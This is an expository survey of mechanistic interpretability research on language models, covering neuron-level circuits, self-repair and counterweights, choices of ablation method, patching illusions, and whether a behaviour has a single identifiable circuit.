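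In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This makes a circuit for one prompt easier to read, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different prompts. One fact often involved many neurons, so researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get the fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a concept can be spread across many neurons and still be understandable.

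There is also a theoretical reason to expect neurons to be cleaner than the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each token position to carry the outputs of about 459,000 neurons and the attention heads. If the argument is right, learned features may be more useful for the residual stream than for MLP neurons.

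Neurons also work fairly well for practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons' output vectors could steer models about as well as trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These results may not hold for unusual prompts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this concern about Goodfire's research and notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A neuron's main role on ordinary text may poorly predict its effect on an unusual prompt, especially one that activates one of its rare roles.

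### A small share can still be a large number

The finding that a model can do without 92.2% of its activations comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model needed to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed many more of them.

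| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuit for agreement, because that circuit has to preserve only the difference between two verbs' logits, while these models have to preserve nearly all of their predictive accuracy across ordinary text. But the results suggest that a complete account of a large model's predictions would involve far more neurons than anyone could read, even if every neuron had a clear label.

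inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire result depends on what one counts. The original test left one always-active MLP in each layer untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

### Training a model to have simpler circuits

Another option is to train a model so that its neurons form simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. A sparse autoencoder instead limits how many features are active and leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

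For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a line of Python code, they then removed as many nodes as they could while preserving the behaviour. They replaced the removed nodes with average activations, as in other tests of faithfulness. In Llama, even a circuit with few neurons can still have about 100,000 edges, and fewer connections should help with this problem.

Gao and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as unusually easy to understand. But a weight-sparse model may do a task differently from an ordinary model, so its circuit can't show which neurons Llama uses for the same task.

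## When do interventions mislead about which neurons matter?

Researchers test a circuit, whether they built it from neurons or from learned features, by changing activations and measuring the output. Even when the output changes, the obvious conclusion about which parts the model normally uses can be wrong.

### Backups and counterweights

Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, which should have badly weakened the model's preference for "Mary". The logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching showed that other heads were now raising Mary's score, and the researchers called the eight strongest of these heads "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied the repeated name.

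The name movers were producing the answer before they were removed, even though other parts of the model could take over, just as the mains power a hospital's lights even though a generator can replace them. Someone who saw only the 5% would miss this and conclude that the name movers hardly matter. The case fits poorly with the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, because the model would have answered "Mary" without the name movers.

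Later parts of a network often compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

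Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text. They measured

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Researchers have found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

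Some of this self-repair happens without any other head or neuron responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor about 2% smaller. The smaller divisor raises the remaining 9.5 to about 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

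*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts were active before the damage, as counterweights that oppose the signal in proportion to its strength. The word "repair" suggests instead that they switch on afterwards. The table compares a backup that adds 2 once the main signal is nearly gone with a counterweight that always subtracts half of the signal.

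| Main signal | Backup adds | Output with backup | Counterweight adds | Output with counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the signal of 4 lowers the output by 2 in both cases, so a full ablation can't distinguish them, but halving the signal can.

Ahmad and colleagues did this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of its preference for the right verdict. The researchers weakened and reversed these neurons' signal in steps and measured how much 81 later neurons and directions contributed. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at two others fairly well.

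This is good evidence that counterweights exist, but it comes from one task, and the researchers had selected parts whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already traced 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to the two negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score in normal runs, and found that the backup heads work differently.

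Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, even without ablation, layers in five of seven open model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. A layer's direct contribution can therefore overstate how much of its signal survives, and ablating the layer can understate how much the model relies on it. This reversal can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because neighbouring layers there don't show it.

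### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

While the main components are working, ablating a fully dormant backup has no more effect than ablating an irrelevant component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They rank the candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time.

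On Gong and colleagues' prompts, removing GPT-2's three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It did so only 40% of the time when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was finding backups for the name movers in particular.

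They also removed the name movers while holding the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate. The logit difference then fell sharply. Adding such heads to a circuit that lacked them reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The method requires researchers to identify the main heads first, so it can't help if an earlier test missed those heads because their backups compensated for the removal.

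### What value should replace the activation?

Zero looks like the natural way to switch a neuron off, but many neurons are never near zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value $v$ on a scale,

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the current one. When the model reads the true statement, $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2. Leaving the neuron at 3 gives 1, the normal signal. Setting it to 2 gives 0, which removes the signal, and setting it to 1 gives −1, which is the signal for "false". Setting it to 0 gives −2, so zeroing the neuron pushes the model towards "false" twice as hard as a real false statement would. On the false statement, zeroing the neuron makes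 the correct signal twice as strong.

| Ablation | Value written in | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole activation, including any part that never changes | The model may never normally meet this value |
| Mean | An average over many prompts | What differs between prompts | The average may suit some prompts much better than others |
| Resampling | The value from another prompt | What differs between prompts, replaced by another prompt's information | The result depends on which prompt supplies the value |

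Resampling needs many draws because a single draw can be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation. On average, these values removed the layer's contribution, but single draws varied a lot.

The choice of ablation method also affects self-repair through rescaling. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation reduced the divisor used in rescaling on every token, mean ablation on 99% and resampling on 91%. Zeroing another head in the last attention layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's own contribution had been increasing that logit.

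### Twelve neurons that seem to know about capitals

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small pilot by a single researcher, gives a clear example of zero ablation and resampling giving conflicting results. In the first of its two studies, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers, mostly by how much zeroing them hurt the answer, which was either measured or estimated.

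Zeroing all 12 selected neurons lowered the correct option's lead in logits by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. The results also held for rephrased questions, and zeroing the same neurons lowered the lead by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that these neurons help the model name capitals.

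But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed the lead by about 1% or less. Replacing them with their average on other questions made no difference either. Their activations hardly varied, typically differing from their average on the other questions by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons removed a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, and there was no sign that this signal carried any information about Paris.

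The neurons may still do something that all the questions require, such as helping the model choose between listed options. Resampling their values from similar questions would miss this role, because the values are nearly the same for every question. Zeroing the neurons tests whether the model depends on them, but not whether they encode the answer.

The random neurons didn't expose this problem because most neurons have little effect on any one answer, so a selected group will easily have more. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, uses a stricter control by comparing each ablation with changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. It found that the network's compensation depended on what the block had computed rather than on the size of the change.

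### How many of the twelve does the answer need?

Yavuz's second study follows up on a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on clean neurons. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", and removing a group of 18 neurons made it answer "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 24%, compared with 91% after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not that the model needs all 18 neurons.

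Yavuz used three smaller models and didn't test those 18 neurons. The study asked 20 questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives "Simba" and the second gives "Scar". The models got nearly every separate fact right but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. The analysis included only questions that a model answered with a clear enough lead.

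For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" or its equivalent. The patch counted as flipping the answer if the model then gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar". Twelve neurons have only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
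|---|---|---|---|
| Questions analysed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Using all 12 neurons also changed the models' written answers, which began with the first-step answer on nine questions for Qwen, nine for Llama and eight for Gemma.

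Two subsets that share no neurons can each flip the answer without being separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so separate subsets are easy to find. If the lead is 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Among the questions that the full group flipped, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with a lead below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs testing again.

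The patches carried some relevant content. They typically raised the logit of the first-step answer by 4.1 and lowered that of the correct answer by 3.7. Patching the same neurons had an effect equal to 152% to 189% of the correct answer's lead on their own questions, but only 9% to 18% on other questions. However, patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the lead. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the correct answer, which doesn't require any information about Simba.

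The results come from at most 11 questions per model, in models with under 2 billion parameters. Yavuz changed activations only at the last token and compared each group with just one random group. The selection also favoured neurons that matter individually, so it could miss neurons that work only in combination. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their logits and didn't check what the model would write after patching them. The study still shows that patching 12 neurons can change the answer when patching four of them would have been enough.

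### Waking up an unused pathway

Researchers also patch single directions in a layer's activations, since a concept may be spread over many neurons. If $a$ and $a'$ are the activation vectors from the current run and another run, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

$$a + \left(v \cdot a' - v \cdot a\right) v$$

The intervention changes only the part along $v$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how it can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

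Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron passes $x$ to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

If the current input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5, patching the third neuron changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output becomes 5. Patching the direction halfway between the first two neurons instead changes the activations to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The first neuron's activation differs by 4 between the two runs, and this patch adds half of that difference to the second neuron, which is never active in a normal run.

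In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used a search method to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to carry the order of the two names in the indirect-object task. They compared it with a direction found in the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the names, where 100% means the model gives both names equal logits.

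| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 124% |

(For the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the name movers can't use to decide where to attend.)

Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the correct answer. The search still found effective directions after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. These results suggest that the direction worked because the search could create a route through the MLP, and that the MLP doesn't normally carry the order of the names. The residual stream is a safer place to search because everything earlier layers send forward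 at that position has to pass through it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these patches as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test rules out good explanations. When they removed the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction in the toy network, patching what remained gave an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, even though that neuron carries the signal.

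That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues do, changes the result:

| Direction patched | Whole direction | Disconnected part removed | Disconnected part removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between the first two | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the third neuron look worse, but it restores the full effect for both the third neuron and the suspect direction. Neither version of the test identifies the right one, so Wu and colleagues' broader objection to the toy example holds. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden activations would swap the two directions' roles.

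The case for a real illusion has to rest on the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues call that evidence weak too, because the MLP patch changed which name the model rated more likely only 4.2% of the time, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that a component responsible for nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. They concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP where a search succeeds. The result with random weights supports them, since a method that succeeds on random weights can't show what the layer learned in training. To claim that a direction drives a prediction, researchers need evidence that the model uses it without a patch.

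### Editing a fact somewhere else

Makelov and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues in which edits to a fact worked even in layers where, according to causal tracing, the fact was not stored. So when editing a middle-layer MLP in GPT-2 XL changes the model's output to place the Space Needle in Paris, that success is not enough to confirm that tracing located the fact correctly.

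The form of the edit helps to explain this. It changes the MLP's output matrix from $W$ to

$$W' = W + a b^\top$$

For activations $x$, the edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output. The vector $b$ makes this term large when the subject is the Space Needle, and $a$ pushes the model towards "Paris". The edit can work even if the layer never held the old fact. The layer only needs activations that identify the subject and an output that can affect the answer, and many layers have both.

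Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, each of these edits had nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the effect almost vanished. The edits can therefore work in the same way as the suspect patches, by activating a previously unused pathway.

An edit that works through a route the model doesn't normally use is fine for someone who only wants the model to say "Paris", but its success isn't evidence of where the fact was stored. For the same reason, the finding by Hase and colleagues doesn't refute causal tracing. An edit would probably have worked whether or not the fact was stored at the edited location, so tracing needs support from other experiments.

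### Controls for a claim about neurons

The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b already passes a test that Yavuz's capital neurons fail. When they replaced its activations with values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the model preferred the opposite verb. A nearly constant signal could not have done that. Someone who wanted to show that a group of neurons carries the subject's number could add these controls:

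- Patch in values from a different sentence with the same grammatical number. The preferred verb should stay the same, and a large drop in its lead would suggest that the patch disrupts the model in some other way.
- Compare the group with many random groups from the same layers, and with unrelated disturbances of the same size.
- Compare zero, mean and resampling ablation. If only zeroing has an effect, the neurons may supply a constant that the model needs.
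- Ablate the group, then test the remaining components again to look for backups.
- For a direction spread over several neurons, patch the whole component too, and check whether the direction's effect depends on a part that can't reach the output.
- Choose the neurons on one set of prompts and test them on another.
- Report the original logit difference and the sizes of the subsets that are enough to change the answer.

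The last control requires many more interventions as the number of neurons grows. Testing every subset of 12 neurons takes 4,096 interventions per prompt, and 18 neurons would take 262,144. For the roughly 200 neurons in Llama's agreement circuit, the number of subsets has 61 digits, so researchers can test only a sample.

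## Does one behaviour in one model have a single circuit?

Two different groups of neurons in the same model could both meet all of those controls. Yavuz found separate subsets of neurons that could each flip the same answer, which hints at this. Separately trained models can also differ, as the Pythia training runs relied on anything from one to five heads. Neither result settles whether a single trained model has one circuit for each behaviour.

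Anyone with an open model's weights can calculate what any intervention on it would do. But the whole model is too large to serve as an explanation, so researchers look for a smaller one, and several may meet the same standard. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that does. Tests of a network's components can fail to determine the explanation, much as inputs and outputs often fail to determine the network.

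### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability on networks small enough to check every circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried two search strategies.

In the circuit-first strategy, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what that part computes. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched each neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

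A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, and it computes

$$f = \max(0,\, a+b) \qquad g = \max(0,\, a+b-0.5) \qquad y = 3f - 4g$$

| Inputs equal to 1 | $f$ | $g$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To interpret a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to decide which activations count as "on". $f$ computes OR if it counts as on at 1 and above, and AND if it counts as on only at 2. The same is true of $g$. The network could therefore be computing "$f$ and not $g$", with $f$ as OR and $g$ as AND, or "$g$ and not $f$", with the roles reversed. Both interpretations fit every row of the table.

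Intervening on $f$ can show whether it computes OR or AND. When both inputs are 0, setting $f$ to 1 raises the output to 3. This makes sense if $f$ computes OR, because $f$ is now on and $g$ is off. If $f$ computes AND, an activation of 1 still counts as off, so the output shouldn't have changed.

The algorithm-first strategy relies on interventions like this one. The researcher starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold the results of its intermediate steps. The researcher then replaces those neurons' values with the ones they take on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A mapping between steps and neurons is perfect if the prediction is right for every such replacement.

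Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. They tested only two on their example network and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula. Interventions ruled out one interpretation of the simpler network, but they left many possible interpretations of this one.

### More neurons and more tasks

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. These counts are too low because Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

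Training a network on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, trained to compute between one and six logic gates at once, the number fell until there were about four gates and then levelled off. A network that computes more gates may have less spare capacity for alternative circuits.

Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, and these two differences have opposite effects. The experiments varied size and number of tasks separately, so they can't show which effect would be larger in a language model.

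Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, forms a valid circuit for the full network. But those last layers have only three neurons each, so this is still mainly evidence about small networks.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, which makes it unusually easy to explain in several ways. A wrong explanation has more chances to fail when the behaviour covers thousands of different prompts. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but think someone would need to show why.

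### Searching a language model for dissimilar circuits

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that do the same task with different edges. They mostly looked for sheaves, their term for circuits that still work when all edges outside the circuit carry zero.

The search gives each edge $e$ an adjustable score $l_e$, and a function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability of keeping the edge. Training adjusts the scores to minimise a weighted sum of four penalties. Three of them discourage wrong answers, large circuits, and circuits whose removal leaves the behaviour intact. The fourth is new. If $R$ is a circuit from an earlier search and $E$ is the set of all edges, the fourth penalty is

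$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

so the search pays a price for reusing edges from $R$.

For indirect-object identification, this produced circuits A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each preferred the correct name on every prompt. Chen and colleagues measured their similarity by dividing the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{96}{2{,}351} \approx 4.1\%$$

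They describe this as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, so A and B share roughly twice as much as expected by chance, which is still very little. Across nine tests, which also covered grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits had overlaps of 4.1% to 11.0% and accuracies above 91%.

It is less clear that A and B are independent ways of doing the task. Removing A's edges from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing. If B could work without A, the model should have kept choosing the right name, unless the model's other edges interfered. The 96 edges that A and B share may have a disproportionately large effect.

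Across 20 runs of the search, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all 20. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone chose the correct name more than 90% of the time. These results suggest a common core, though Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against one.

### Three edges that nearly do the task

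Chen and colleagues found that three of those 11 edges reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. These three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, one of two heads that lower the correct name's score in the intact model. The chain supplies the information that the head copies but nothing to direct its attention, so the head probably attends about equally to every word. If it lowers a name's score each time the name appears, it lowers the score of "John" twice and of "Mary" only once, which would explain how it produces the correct answer alone. If this explanation is right, the three edges reach the answer by a method that the full model doesn't use, and a circuit's success in isolation is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

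Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is necessary, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. That drop is harder to interpret. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the extra damage from removing a second must involve other routes through the same components.

When they banned all three edges from the search, no circuit reached 80% accuracy on the full set of prompts. They did find good circuits without the three edges after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. The answer is the first name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second name if the prompt starts "When John and Mary" instead. The split makes the task easier, because a circuit that always picks the first name would get every prompt in one group right without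 detecting which name is repeated. The circuits found after the split are therefore weak evidence that the original task has no core.

Other discovery methods also gave varying circuits. ACDC found different edges when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads in a layer. With another method, edge pruning, some of the variation came from how little the circuit had to preserve. The overlap between runs fell as low as 6.4% when the circuit only had to get the answer right, but no lower than 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

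Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, any set of edges with a large enough total gives the right answer. Because there are about 75 million ways to choose five edges from 100, many sets will have nearly the same total. The argument depends on the edges' effects adding up, which they don't when one edge matters only if another is present.

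### Different edges with the same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying how common the words in the prompt were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten others, and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the sixth.

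They used words from four frequency bands, plus a control that sampled words according to their natural frequency. They drew three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on every set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and circuits from different bands by 36.6%. The difference was statistically reliable, which might suggest that the model handles rare and common words differently.

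Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether edges found in only one of the five conditions were specialised for that condition by adding them to the edges found in all five. If they were specialised, they should have helped mostly on the words from their own condition. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on those words and by 73.3 points on words from the other conditions, which is 97% as much. In the other models, the gain on words from other conditions was 81% to 96% as large. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy, except in the smallest model, which performed too poorly to give a stable estimate.

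In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

Finding no specialisation would mean little if the method could not detect it, so they also trained small models on a task with two different rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another that it should use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components in six models. In those models, the added edges gave no benefit under the other rule, so the method can detect specialisation when it is strong.

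The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, using sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and "is" or "are". Circuits again differed in their edges, but edges specific to one band worked 94% to 99% as well on the others. The edges that appeared in most conditions were also enough to recover almost all of the accuracy.

A coarse level of description can hide these differences. Suppose a head has ten outgoing edges and a circuit contains one of them. An edge-level test keeps only that edge, while a source-level test keeps all ten. Source-level testing raised the measured accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher using it could wrongly conclude that those edges were almost enough alone, when much of the accuracy came from edges outside the circuit.

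### Where the two studies disagree

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-2 | Five Pythia models |
| What they varied | The search, with a penalty for reusing edges | The frequency of the words, and the sample of prompts |
| What removed edges carry | Zero | Values from a corrupted prompt |
| What circuits have to preserve | The right answer | The model's full output probabilities |
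| Overlap | 4.1% for the two name circuits | 37% to 79% on average, depending on the model |
| Shared edges | 11 edges in all 20 circuits | A core in most conditions that is almost sufficient |

The studies' different methods help explain the gap between their overlaps. One study penalised overlap and required circuits only to produce the right answer. The other used an ordinary search and required circuits to reproduce all the output probabilities, a requirement that also raised the overlap in the edge-pruning experiment.

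The studies also define a shared core differently. An edge that appears in 95% of searches has only a 36% chance of appearing in all 20, so keeping only the edges found in every search can discard edges that nearly every circuit uses. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw this in their largest model, where the edges found in all five conditions alone achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

Researchers disagree about what the variation means. The search may be noisy, several small circuits may each adequately summarise one computation, or the model may have several independent routes to the answer. Chen and colleagues favour independent routes that are all active in normal use. Bayat Makou and colleagues find direct support for the first two explanations and consider independent routes possible but unproven. Their caution seems right, because a circuit that works with the rest of the model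 set to zero may not be a route the intact model uses.

The evidence for a single mechanism is also incomplete. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. About 48% of the circuits were mainly in early layers, and about 44% were mainly in late ones.

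Mahale also checked whether circuits got the same prompts right. Circuits that share a mechanism should usually fail on some of the same prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance from the circuits' accuracies, was 0.015. This partly reflects poor circuits, since a third of them had only ten edges and the least accurate were right about half the time. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where accuracy reached 95%.

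Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in every model but the smallest, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. The circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The reported agreement therefore adds little evidence that the circuits share a mechanism.

Their patching results are stronger. When they copied the residual stream from a prompt with words from one band into a prompt with words from another, the model predicted the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, again in every model except the smallest. This is good evidence that the full model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it doesn't show that any two of the 75 circuits carry out the same steps.

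### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues apply this view to the dispute over patches that activate unused pathways, since such a patch can still be useful for changing the model's answer.

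This is reasonable for someone who tests the explanation for the particular use they have in mind, but it doesn't support claims about which components drive a prediction. The three-edge chain in GPT-2 predicts most of the answers, but anyone who took it as a description of the model would probably be wrong about what head 7 does. Explanations that agree on the tested prompts can also disagree on new ones.

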